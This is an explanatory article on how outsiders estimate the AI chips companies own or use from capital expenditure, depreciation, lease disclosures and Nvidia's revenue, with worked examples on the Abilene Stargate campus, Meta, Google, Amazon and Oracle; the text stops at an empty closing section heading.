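# Estimating AI compute holdings from capital expenditure, depreciation and lease disclosures

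## What it means to hold AI compute, and what company accounts record

AI compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. Nearly all of it comes from AI chips, also called accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Most companies do not publish how many chips they have, so outsiders estimate the number from what a company spends on equipment, how quickly it depreciates that equipment, what rent it has committed to pay and what its suppliers report selling.

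Investors and people who forecast AI progress want such estimates. The estimates might also help check what a developer tells a regulator. If the developer declares how much computing it does for training, research and serving customers, its accounts might show whether it has more compute than those uses need.

How much AI compute a company has depends first on what counts as having it. A company can have chips that are on order, delivered but not yet installed, recorded as assets on its books, housed in someone else's building, or rented by the hour. Each arrangement appears differently in the accounts, sometimes in another company's accounts instead.

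### Six states of a chip

Six states of a chip are worth distinguishing. A chip is ordered when a buyer has signed a contract for it, delivered when the vendor has handed it over, and owned by whoever has title to it. It is installed when it sits in a data center with power, cooling and network connections, ready to work. It is rented out when the owner sells time on it to somebody else, and used when a developer can run its own work on it. Several states can apply at once. For example, a cloud company may own, install and rent out a chip that an AI developer uses.

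Months can pass between a chip's delivery and its installation, though people often treat the two as the same. Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates who owns and who uses the world's AI chips, starts mostly from chip vendors' revenue. Vendors record a sale when hardware reaches their immediate customer, which is sometimes a server assembler that must still ship it to the data center. There are few good measurements of the deployment lag, the time between a chip's recorded sale and its first use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, which put installation time at about three months and had cut it to weeks by late 2025. In early 2025, many buyers of Nvidia's GB200 reportedly waited months to use chips that vendors had already sold, because the racks had heating problems.

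### Who holds the chips at Abilene

At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, these states are split among several companies. Stargate is a $500 billion data-center program of OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT), the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists Abilene as the program's most advanced site.

None of the three owns the buildings. Crusoe, a data-center developer, builds and operates them with outside money. Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion joint venture for the first two buildings with funds of the investment firm Blue Owl and with Primary Digital Infrastructure, and Crusoe (2025) announced that the venture had grown to $15 billion and eight buildings. The 2024 announcement identified the tenant only as "a Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant" (a hyperscaler is one of the largest owners of data centers). According to a Financial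 Times report quoted by Siegler, Crusoe and Blue Owl own the site, and Oracle leases it for 15 years, buys about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips to put in it, and leases the computing power to OpenAI. The Financial Times also reported that Stargate, the venture whose name the campus uses, had not invested in the site.

So OpenAI works on chips that it does not own, in halls that the chips' owner does not own either.

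Delivery dates can also refer to different events. Crusoe reported that Oracle began delivering racks to the Abilene site in June 2025, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates from satellite images and company statements that the first building was fully operational around 26 September. A year later, Oracle told investors that it had delivered 131,000 GPUs at the site in a single quarter. It also said that six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, "have now been delivered to the customer", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. In these successive statements, "delivered" refers first to chips arriving at a hall and then to finished capacity passing to OpenAI. Epoch AI takes the handover to mean that the chips are installed and ready, which is sensible because Oracle supplies the chips and not the buildings. At the Stargate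 site in Shackelford County, by contrast, the developer's delivery date for the first building is the day the tenant receives it empty.

The evidence for Abilene's last two buildings is weaker. Epoch AI counts them as working from 1 November 2026 because Building 8 looked in March much as Building 3 had the previous September, seven months before an April opening. But the same page elsewhere dates Building 3's opening to late May, which would move the estimate for Building 8 to late November. A few weeks matter little for a campus this old, but many chip counts rely on similar inferences.

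Other sites divide these roles differently from the Stargate site in Abilene. Next door, Crusoe is putting up two more buildings and a power plant for Microsoft, after OpenAI declined the project (Fortune, 2026). Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* lists Microsoft as the owner of the chips there and as their likely user. At two other Stargate sites, SoftBank will own the hardware. OpenAI can also be the tenant itself, as at the campus described in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). A cloud company's data centers may also hold chips that belong to its customer. In June 2026, Oracle reported that in most of its recent large AI contracts the customer had either prepaid for the GPUs or bought them and supplied them to Oracle. It put the prepaid and customer-supplied portions at $75 billion. An analyst who credited Oracle with every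 chip in its data centers would therefore overestimate its holdings.

### H100-equivalents

Chips differ widely in speed, so comparing Abilene with, say, a fleet of Google TPUs requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the 1,979 trillion of an Nvidia H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. A GB200 is about 2.53 H100e, so 400,000 of them are 1.01 million H100e. Epoch AI's figure for the campus is 1.019 million, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both numbers are based on 50,000 chips per building.

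The 50,000 figure must refer to chips, although Crusoe wrote that each building would operate "up to 50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s", and an NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips. Each building has 103 megawatts of IT power, which is power for the computing equipment alone, without cooling. A GB200 draws about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the network, so 50,000 chips need roughly 104 megawatts. Fifty thousand racks would hold 3.6 million chips and need about 7.5 gigawatts.

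H100e rates chips by peak arithmetic speed. It does not account for how much memory a chip has, how fast it reads that memory or how well it exchanges data with its neighbors, although memory speed often limits how fast a trained model generates text. Older chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic count at their 16-bit speed. In discussing Huawei, which has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute by rated speed, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) acknowledges that ratings may not reflect real-world performance. Two fleets with the same H100e can therefore do different amounts of work, and a regulator comparing a declaration with an H100e total would have to allow for that.

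### Owner and user

Epoch AI's data-center records define the owner as whoever owns the AI hardware, and the users as the AI labs that use the compute. The owner may not own or operate the building. Each entry is marked with a confidence level. Of 96 sites, 86 have a recorded owner and 71 have a recorded user, so users seem harder to identify than owners.

For companies as a whole, the definition is looser. Epoch AI attributes ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria" and advises against using its figures for financial analysis. Chips that a tech company owns jointly with outside investors, often through a separate legal entity, may count as the tech company's. Epoch AI also warns that the figures track "ownership, not usage", so chips that a developer rents count as the cloud company's. This is a reasonable way to describe who controls compute, but Epoch's "owner" can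 differ from the owner in company accounts.

A company may own far less or far more compute than its AI lab uses. OpenAI owns very little hardware, yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, almost none of which would appear among its assets. Google owned around 5 million H100e at about that time, while its lab Google DeepMind used perhaps 1.6 million, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Even if DeepMind declared all its workloads accurately, Google would still own about three times the compute needed to run them. Cloud customers, search and advertising use all or a large part of the difference. An excess over the declared workloads is therefore not evidence of hidden work until someone has accounted for the parent company's other business.

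Epoch AI counts chips as "used" by a developer if they are available to it, whether or not they are busy at a given moment. This is the right definition for checking a declaration, because an idle chip could do undeclared work. It is harder to decide whether to count the compute that cloud companies use to run a developer's models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for this compute and books all the revenue, whereas before 2026 OpenAI did not pay for the compute that Microsoft used in this way and booked only a fifth of the revenue. Epoch follows each company's accounting, and estimates that the choice could change a developer's total by 10 to 25%.

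### The statements and the filings

Financial statements record money and obligations, so readers can only infer a company's chip holdings from them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) explains the main types of statement. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, and its statements are good examples of each type.

An income statement starts with revenue for a period and subtracts the costs of earning it, leaving a profit or a loss. Oracle's profit for the year to 31 May 2026 was $17.1 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Oracle, Adding It Up*. A cash-flow statement records cash received and paid over the same period, in three parts: operating activities (running the business), investing activities (mainly buying and selling long-lived assets) and financing activities (borrowing, repaying, issuing shares). Purchases of servers,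 buildings and land fall under investing activities, and their total is capital expenditure, or capex. Oracle's operations generated $32.0 billion in cash that year and it spent $55.7 billion on capex, $23.7 billion more than its operations generated.

A company spreads the cost of equipment over the equipment's useful life, so it can report a profit in a year when paying for equipment leaves it short of cash. Each year's share of the cost, called depreciation, is an expense on the income statement. The cost not yet depreciated stays on the balance sheet, which lists what the company owns and owes on one day. On Oracle's balance sheet, net property, plant and equipment rose from $43.5 billion to $67.9 billion in the six months to 30 November 2025. A large share of that is presumably GPUs, but the figure is a single dollar total for all these assets.

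More of the information needed to estimate chip holdings is in the footnotes, where companies explain their accounting policies and list leases and purchase commitments. Management's discussion of the results can also help, since the SEC requires it to cover known trends and uncertainties that would materially affect those results.

Public companies in the United States file this information with the SEC. The 10-K is the annual report; Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026) covers the year just described. The 10-Q is a quarterly report, which is less detailed and unaudited. A company files an S-1 before it first sells shares to the public, and it may contain the first full set of accounts that outsiders can read.

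### Ten thousand chips through the books

A hypothetical company whose accounting year ends in December buys 10,000 accelerators for $40,000 each, including servers, and depreciates them in equal amounts over five years. The table gives the entries in millions of dollars.

| Date | Event | Balance sheet | Cash-flow statement | Income statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, February | Company signs the order | No entry; commitment of 400 in the footnotes | – | – |
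| April | Company pays a deposit | Cash −100, prepayments +100 | Investing −100 | – |
| July | Chips arrive | Equipment +400, prepayments −100, bills to pay +300 | – | – |
| October | Company pays the rest; chips start work | Cash −300, bills to pay −300; equipment −20 by year-end | Investing −300 | Depreciation 20 |
| Years 2 to 5 | Chips run | Equipment −80 a year | – | Depreciation 80 a year |
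| Year 6, to September | Chips run | Equipment −60, to zero | – | Depreciation 60 |
| Year 8 | Company scraps the chips | Original cost and accumulated depreciation, 400 each, both come off | – | – |

Estimating new chips from each quarter's capex in these accounts would give the wrong answer twice in the first year. The company records $100 million of capex in the second quarter but receives no chips. The 10,000 chips arrive in the third quarter, when it records no capex because it has not yet paid the balance. Over the full year, capex matches the chips received.

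From the second year on, the company records no capex for these chips, although all of them are running, so counting the fleet requires adding up several years of purchases. Depreciation tracks the fleet more closely, at a steady $80 million a year. But management chooses the five-year depreciation period, and investors dispute that choice. Also, from October of year 6 the chips have a book value of zero and the company records no depreciation on them, although all 10,000 keep working until they are scrapped in year 8.

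None of these entries includes the number 10,000. A large company would not show the $400 million separately either, because it would include that amount in totals that also cover buildings, network equipment and other items. Epoch AI notes that the hyperscalers regularly report their capex but do not break out how much of it goes to AI chips.

If the company instead leases the same chips for five years at $95 million a year, the contract appears only in the footnotes, as a lease not yet commenced, until the chips are handed over. The company then records a right-of-use asset and an equal lease liability on its balance sheet, each about $400 million if it discounts the payments at 6%. The lease never appears in the purchase line under investing activities. Accounting rules sort leases into two classes. In one, the yearly cost is a single lease expense on the income statement and the cash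 payments fall under operating activities, while in the other, the cost is split into depreciation and interest and most of the cash payments fall under financing.

Renting chips by the hour leaves the least evidence in a company's accounts. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 10,000 chips around the clock costs about $175 million a year. The company records this as research and development expense if the chips train models and as cost of revenue if they serve customers. The payments fall under operating activities in the cash flow statement, and no asset appears on the balance sheet. If the company has promised a minimum spend over several years, the footnotes should include it among contractual commitments, usually combined with other items. Meta, for example, reported about $30 billion of non-cancelable commitments for 2026, with cloud computing as one item among several. The cloud company lists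 the same 10,000 chips as equipment on its own balance sheet, so adding its chips to the renter's would count each one twice.

A company filing can come close to separating owned chips from rented ones. SpaceX, which acquired the AI developer xAI and its Colossus data centers, filed an S-1 in May 2026. Depreciation of GPUs, which covers chips SpaceX owns, rose by $1.673 billion in 2025. Expenses for "infrastructure and cloud computing" rose by $1.44 billion within research and development and by $412 million within cost of revenue. These expenses probably combine rent for other companies' chips with the cost of SpaceX's own networks and buildings, and the filing does not split them. Epoch AI, which drew on the filing, could therefore give only a wide range for capacity outside Colossus at the end of 2025, 30,000 to 120,000 H100e, compared with at least 554,000 at Colossus.

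In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX still owns and depreciates the rented chips, but its own lab can no longer use them.

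## Turning capital expenditure into a chip count

The largest buyers of AI chips publish their capex every quarter, and a short formula converts it into an estimate of the chips they bought:

chips = capex × share spent on AI × share of that spent on accelerators ÷ price per chip

Companies disclose their capex, but outsiders have to estimate the share spent on AI, the share of AI spending that goes to accelerators, and the price per chip. Only the two shares multiplied together affect the chip count. For the same capex, spending 80% on AI and 42% of that on accelerators buys as many chips as spending 60% and 56%, because both put about a third of capex into accelerators. The accelerator share and the price also have to cover the same equipment. Nvidia's data-center revenue includes networking gear, for example, so an estimate based on a company's payments to Nvidia should use a price per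 chip that includes networking. Using the price of a bare chip would overstate the count.

### What the companies count as capex

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta together spent just over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their full-year guidance totals $720–740 billion.

| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 | Guidance for 2026 | Latest split |
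|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | About $220 billion | 65% for the cloud business, AWS |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | 65% servers and networking, 35% data centers (technical infrastructure only) |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About $170 billion | About 75% short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | – |

Other published totals cover different companies or different kinds of payment. The rating agency Moody's projected $785 billion for 2026 and nearly $1 trillion for 2027 (Lichtenberg, *Communities are blocking billions in data centers*, 2026), but it also counted Oracle and CoreWeave. A FactSet estimate of nearly $800 billion includes finance leases and customer prepayments (EconoTimes, *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision*, 2026).

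Leases are the main reason that two companies' capex figures may not be comparable. Accounting rules treat an operating lease much like rent, and companies leave it out of capex. The rules treat a finance lease much like a purchase on credit, and companies usually include it, but in different ways. Microsoft (2026) reported $41 billion of capex for April to June 2026, roughly the sum of the $35.8 billion it paid in cash for property and equipment and $5.6 billion of finance leases, mostly for large data-center sites. Meta (2026) counts only the principal it repays on its finance leases. A ten-year finance lease worth $1 billion would therefore add $1 billion to Microsoft's capex in the quarter it began, but only about $25 million a quarter to Meta's. Amazon's own figures are inconsistent because the quarterly total in the table includes finance leases, while the company's guidance is for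 "cash CapEx".

A change in accounting estimates can also change a company's capex even if it builds the same things. In July 2026, Microsoft extended the useful life of its data centers and offices from 15 to 25 years. A lease that covers most of a building's life normally counts as a finance lease. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will be operating leases, which its capex excludes. The company therefore lowered its 2026 forecast to about $175 billion and said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged. In October it cut the forecast again, to about $170 billion. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reported that the company had seen delays in capacity it expected from third parties. An analyst who assumed that a fixed share of Microsoft's capex goes to GPUs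 would have lowered the GPU estimate both times, even though the first cut was unrelated to GPUs and the second may have been too.

### Equipment and buildings

Microsoft's breakdown of capital expenditure is the most useful because it separates short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, from buildings and other long-lived assets. In July to September 2025, roughly half of its $34.9 billion in capital expenditure went on short-lived assets, including replacements for worn-out servers and networking equipment (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). The share was about two-thirds in April to June 2026. It was about three-quarters in the following quarter, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

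Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets rose from about $17 billion to $27 billion and then $34 billion. These dollar amounts are a better guide than the percentages, because moving leases out of capex raises the short-lived percentage even if Microsoft buys no extra equipment. But they are only an upper limit on what Microsoft spent on accelerators, because they include ordinary CPUs, for which Microsoft reports growing demand as its customers combine AI with other software.

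Alphabet's split looks similar but is harder to compare over time. Its 65% for the third quarter of 2026 covers servers and networking. A year earlier, according to Converge Digest, the company gave 60% for servers and 40% for data centers and networking together. Because networking moved from the second category to the first, the share for comparable equipment may not have risen, despite the five-point difference. Both categories also combine AI with everything else Google runs. When Alphabet described its technical infrastructure to investors, it listed its own TPUs, Nvidia GPUs, networking equipment and data centers, most of which it builds itself and some of which it leases.

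Amazon's capex includes warehouses and other retail infrastructure, so AWS's capex is a better starting point than the company total. In the third quarter, AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in capex, or 65%. Fitzgerald gives the share as over 73%, which does not match these figures. AWS's capex covers data centers and ordinary cloud servers as well as AI chips.

### Meta in 2025

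Meta is a good company to try the formula on because it relies mainly on Nvidia for its AI chips and has no retail warehouses or large cloud business to subtract. It spent $72 billion on capex in 2025. Epoch AI puts the usual price of a GB200, including its share of the rack and the network, at under $50,000. If a third of Meta's capex, $24 billion, went to Nvidia, and Meta bought only GB200s at $50,000 each, it added 480,000 GPUs. At 2.53 H100e per GPU, that is about 1.21 million H100e.

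This is very close to the growth in Epoch AI's own estimate of Meta's Nvidia fleet, which rose by 1.24 million H100e, from about 603,000 at the end of 2024 to 1.84 million at the end of 2025. The 2024 figure also looks reasonable, because Meta said in January 2024 that it was aiming for the equivalent of 600,000 Hopper GPUs (the Nvidia generation that includes the H100) by the end of that year, although it never confirmed that it reached that target.

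The result depends heavily on inputs that Meta does not disclose. The table below varies one of these inputs at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Input | Range | GPUs | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capex spent on Nvidia | 30% to 50% | 432,000 to 720,000 | 1.09 to 1.82 million |
| Speed of the average GPU | 1.62 to 2.53 H100e | 480,000 | 0.78 to 1.21 million |
| Price per GPU | $50,000 to $40,000 | 480,000 to 600,000 | 1.21 to 1.52 million |

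The estimate is most sensitive to the share of capital expenditure spent on Nvidia. The low end, 30%, is roughly what Epoch AI's figures imply for 2024. The high end, 50%, is the share Microsoft spent on short-lived assets in the third quarter of 2025. This is a generous limit, since it assumes that Meta spent as large a share on equipment as Microsoft did and that all of that spending went to Nvidia.

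The mix of chips matters almost as much. The figure of 1.62 H100e per chip assumes the mix in Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, about three Hoppers for every two of the newer Blackwell chips, such as the GB200. That fleet includes chips from earlier years, so Meta's purchases during 2025 probably contained a larger share of Blackwells. Hoppers also tend to cost less. With OpenAI's mix and an average price of $40,000 per chip, the same $24 billion would buy about 970,000 H100e, a fifth less than the result calculated for GB200s alone.

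Price is the best known of the three. For purchases by CoreWeave in 2025, Epoch AI assumed $30,000 to $40,000 or more per GPU. It also allows for the discounts that the biggest buyers get, which the research firm SemiAnalysis put at 5 to 10% compared with smaller cloud companies. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, they get (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips per dollar as they would at the average price. With *h* at one half, that ratio is 1.03 to 1.06, so the discount changes the count by at most 6%, which is small next to the uncertainty about Meta's share.

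Another mismatch makes the GPU count slightly too low. The calculation divides the $24 billion that reaches Nvidia by the price of a rack, which also covers the server maker's work and parts from other suppliers.

This doesn't cover all of Meta's compute. Meta also buys AMD chips and has deployed hundreds of thousands of accelerators of its own design, called MTIA. Meta (2025) told investors that it would meet some of its needs by contracting with outside cloud companies, whose capex includes the chips Meta rents from them.

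### Why the agreement is partly circular

The close match between 1.21 and 1.24 million is weaker evidence than it looks, because both numbers draw on the same estimates.

The estimate that a third of Meta's capex goes to Nvidia comes from dividing an estimate of Meta's Nvidia purchases by Meta's capex. No Meta filing gives this share. Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025 was roughly $200 billion. If Meta accounted for 11% of it, Meta paid Nvidia about $22 billion, or 30% of its capex. If Meta accounted for 13%, it paid about $26 billion, or 36%. Multiplying capex by this share returns the original estimate of Nvidia purchases because capex cancels out, so the calculation tests little more than whether the price and chip mix are sensible.

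Epoch AI also used capex to set Meta's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue. It started with analysts' estimates for 2024, which put the share at about 11%, and calculated what fraction of Meta's capex went to Nvidia as a result. That fraction grew quickly through 2023 and reached 30% in 2024. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, the fraction would have fallen in 2025, which seemed wrong because AI was presumably driving Meta's spending up. Epoch AI therefore raised the share to about 13%. It also kept the Nvidia spending of Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at a ratio of roughly 3:2:1, in line with trends in their capex.

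Without that increase, the estimated growth in Meta's fleet would have been about 1.05 million H100e instead of 1.24 million. The capex argument therefore accounts for only about 190,000 H100e of the estimate, and the rest is based on Nvidia's revenue and the analysts' figures.

That argument is reasonable but not decisive. A company has to put up buildings before it can fill them, so chips' share of capex can fall for a year during a large expansion and then recover. Microsoft's short-lived share rose from half in the third quarter of 2025 to three-quarters a year later, although accounting changes explain some of the increase. If Meta was at a similar stage in 2025, its Nvidia share may have stayed closer to 11%.

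### Starting from capex instead

Epoch AI also sketched a model that estimates a company's spending on Nvidia from its total capex. The model puts Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 data-center revenue at about 11% and Microsoft's at about 18%. This is a better test of what outsiders can learn from capex, because it does not start from an assumed share of Nvidia's sales.

For Meta, 11% is about $22 billion, which would buy 440,000 GB200s, or 1.11 million H100e. That is 10% less than the growth in the published fleet estimate. For Microsoft, 18% is about $36 billion, again close to a third of its roughly $110 billion of capex. The analysts estimate Microsoft's share at 21%, or $42 billion, and the fleet estimates use that figure. The $6 billion difference would buy 120,000 GPUs at $50,000 each.

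Agreement within 10 or 15% is good for a method that uses so little information. Epoch AI called the results "quite plausibly consistent" with the analysts' estimates and left a full model for future work. However, the direct model does not support raising Meta's share. It gives 11%, which is the analysts' original number, so the case for 13% depends on the trend in Meta's capex and on Nvidia's statements about its largest customers as a group.

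### Google and Amazon

The formula works much less well for companies that design their own accelerators, because an outsider has to divide the spending between two kinds of chip with very different prices.

Google's capex in 2025 was about $90 billion, $18 billion more than Meta's, yet analysts think Google bought less from Nvidia. Both can be true because Google also spent money on its TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that the chips alone cost Google $12–13 billion, based on disclosures by Broadcom, which helps design the TPU and supplies it to Google. The servers, networks and buildings that go with them probably cost several times as much. If the total was three times the cost of the chips, Google had a little over $50 billion left for everything else, about $20 billion less than Meta's entire capex. Google's capex is therefore consistent with the analysts' view, but also with quite a wide range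 of Nvidia purchases.

Differences in price per chip also complicate the count. Google received roughly 2 million TPUs in 2025, so it paid a little over $6,000 for each. That price excludes the server and network, so it is not directly comparable with $50,000 for a GB200 in a finished rack. But Google still gets more chips per dollar because it avoids most of the profit that Nvidia earns on each sale. An analyst who applied Nvidia's prices to all of Google's accelerator spending would therefore miss a large part of its fleet.

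Some TPUs no longer appear in Google's capex. Google now sells TPU systems to other companies, and goods held for sale are counted as inventory, not capex. Alphabet told investors that paying for inventory to support these sales had reduced its cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Broadcom has also taken $21 billion of TPU orders from Anthropic, and chips that Anthropic buys directly would not be in Google's capex either.

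Trainium creates the same difficulty for Amazon, whose capex also includes warehouses. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, according to Epoch AI. Using AWS's capex excludes the warehouses, but that figure still combines spending on Trainium, Nvidia chips and the ordinary servers that most cloud customers rent. For both companies, capex is more useful for ruling out extreme estimates than for estimating the number of chips.

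### Oracle and the $40 billion order

Much less of Oracle's capex goes to things other than computing equipment. The company leases its data centers, and told investors that the "vast majority" of its capex is for revenue-generating equipment, not land, buildings or power. It doesn't start paying for a lease until the landlord delivers the finished building.

Oracle's capex was about $7 billion in each of 2022 and 2023, $11 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, the last being around half of Meta's. If Oracle had spent the same fraction of its capex on Nvidia as Meta and Microsoft, it would have accounted for about 6% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Epoch AI raised this to 7–8% because so little of Oracle's money goes into buildings. That would be $14–16 billion, or 40–46% of Oracle's capex.

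Abilene provides a rough check on this estimate. A 7–8% share implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. Abilene had about 250,000 H100e installed by that September, around half of the implied total. This is plausible, since OpenAI was Oracle's largest cloud customer but not its only one. The check is weak, however, because a share of 6% or 10% would also have been enough to supply Abilene.

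Oracle's capex may become a less reliable guide to how many chips are in its data centers, because when AI customers supply their own GPUs, those chips aren't included in Oracle's capex.

Prices can also be used to check press reports. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on the 400,000 GB200s for Abilene, or $100,000 per chip. At under $50,000 per chip with networking, the order should have cost no more than about $20 billion, so the two reported numbers cannot both describe the same purchase of computing equipment.

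Epoch AI suggests that the $40 billion might cover an expansion beyond 400,000 GPUs or include things other than computing equipment. The second explanation fits the site better. Forty billion dollars would buy 800,000 GB200s, but the eight buildings have enough power for only about half that number, and the two additional buildings next door are for Microsoft.

Epoch AI also objected in April 2026 that Oracle's capex up to then was too small for it to have spent $40 billion on Nvidia equipment for a single project. That objection is now somewhat weaker, because Oracle's capex for the year to May 2026 was $55.7 billion, but the objection to the price still stands. Dividing the $40 billion by a normal price per GPU would have overestimated Oracle's holdings by 400,000 GPUs, or about a million H100e.

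### Spending that runs ahead of chips

Even with the right shares and prices, the formula estimates the chips a company has paid for, including some that are not yet running. Epoch AI assumes a deployment lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of about one quarter. When spending grows quickly, this lag inflates the estimate of running chips. The combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was 22% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. If the chips that started running in the third quarter were those paid for in the second, an estimate based on third-quarter capex would overstate their number by 22%.

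Microsoft said in July 2026 that it had cut the time between receiving new GPUs and putting them to work by nearly 50% in its largest regions over the previous year. Shortening this lag puts more chips to work for a while without extra spending.

Prepayments have the opposite effect, since a deposit enters capex before the chips arrive. Hyperscalers now commit to very large purchases in advance. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, covering energy and inventory as well as infrastructure, compared with expected capex of about $200 billion for the year. Most of the committed amount is not yet in capex, but any deposits Alphabet pays on equipment would be.

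Capex also rises when equipment becomes more expensive. Microsoft said higher component prices had added to its spending in the second quarter of 2026, and in the third quarter it pointed to memory and storage in particular. Lichtenberg reported that Moody's had expected prices of the two main types of memory chip to rise by more than 50% in the first quarter of the year.

A rise in memory prices can change a chip count substantially. If memory makes up a fifth of the price of an AI server and becomes 50% more expensive, the server costs 10% more, and the price of a GPU with its share of the rack rises from, say, $50,000 to $55,000. The midpoint of Meta's capital expenditure guidance for 2026 is $140 billion. A third of that would buy 933,000 GPUs at the old price but only 848,000 at the new one, so an analyst who kept using the 2025 price would overestimate Meta's purchases by 85,000 GPUs.

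## Chip vendors' revenue as a check on buyers' spending

Separate estimates for each buyer can add up to more chips than the vendors sold. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026. About a third of Meta's capex in 2025 seems to have gone to Nvidia, and the same share for all four companies would be $70 billion. But secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) puts Nvidia's revenue from all its hyperscale customers at only $60.1 billion in almost the same three months. A third is therefore probably too high for some of the four, most likely Amazon and Alphabet, which also buy chips of their own design.

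An analyst can estimate the total number of chips Nvidia sold from its revenue, then divide that total among buyers, so the estimates for individual companies cannot add up to more than Nvidia sold. Epoch AI mostly uses this method for its ownership figures. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $193.7 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026 and so nearly matches calendar 2025. Dividing the total among buyers is harder, because Nvidia does not publish what each named company paid.

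### Nvidia's statements about its largest customers

In most quarters, Nvidia has told investors roughly what share of data-center revenue comes from its largest customers. The share is usually about half, but Nvidia sometimes calls these customers "large cloud service providers" and sometimes "hyperscalers". Epoch AI takes the first term to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and the second to mean those four plus Meta, which buys many chips but has no large cloud business. If the four cloud companies make up half of the revenue, the five make up about 60%. Misreading the term would change the estimate of the group's purchases in fiscal 2026 by around $19 billion.

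In May 2026, Nvidia began publishing dollar figures that divide its data-center revenue into Hyperscale, which covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and ACIE (AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise), which includes neoclouds (Nvidia, 2026). Our World in Data (2026) compared eight quarters reported both ways and found that the data-center total had not changed and that Nvidia had merged only categories outside data center. Nvidia also recalculated the split for the previous two years. In August it revised those earlier figures, moving one unnamed company from ACIE to Hyperscale "due to a change in their business model".

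The last two columns below divide Hyperscale revenue by data-center revenue, first with Nvidia's May figures and then with Nvidia's August figures.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's statement at the time | Hyperscale share, May figures | Hyperscale share, August figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud service providers, roughly 45% | 40% | 51% |
| January 2025 | Large cloud service providers, about 50% | 54% | 56% |
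| April 2025 | Large cloud service providers, just under 50% | 45% | 57% |
| July 2025 | Large cloud service providers, about 50% | 58% | 59% |
| January 2026 | Top five cloud providers and hyperscalers, slightly over 50% | 54% | 68% |

The quarter to April 2025 does not fit Epoch AI's reading. Large cloud providers supposedly made up just under 50%, yet Hyperscale, which should include them and Meta, comes to only 45% in the May figures. The quarter to July 2024 has the same problem. Nvidia may have first counted some companies, perhaps large neoclouds, as cloud providers and later put them in ACIE, or it may have revised its estimates of where the chips ended up.

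The new categories can still be described loosely. In August, when ACIE's share was 45%, Nvidia's finance chief said buyers other than hyperscalers made up about half of the data center business (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*).

### Direct and indirect customers

Companies must disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of their revenue, but they can leave out the name. Fortune (2025) reported that "Customer A" accounted for 23% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2025, and "Customer B" for 16%. For all of fiscal 2026, the two largest shares were 22% and 14%, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026).

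Nvidia's customer percentages refer to direct customers, so these may not be Microsoft and Meta. Nvidia defines a direct customer as one that buys from Nvidia itself, and an indirect customer as one that buys Nvidia products through a direct customer. Direct customers include some cloud companies and AI developers, but also distributors and the manufacturers that build chips into servers, such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro. A Foxconn purchase may include chips for several hyperscalers, each of which may also buy through other manufacturers.

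Nvidia's geographic figures have the same limitation. About a fifth of its revenue in fiscal 2026 came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, presumably in large part Foxconn. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-center revenue from those customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

Figures for indirect customers are more useful, although Nvidia has to estimate them from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. In its annual report for fiscal 2024, Nvidia estimated that one unnamed indirect customer accounted for about 19% of total revenue. This customer was very probably Microsoft, since analysts estimate the same share for Microsoft and nothing close to it for any other company.

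### Epoch AI's allocation

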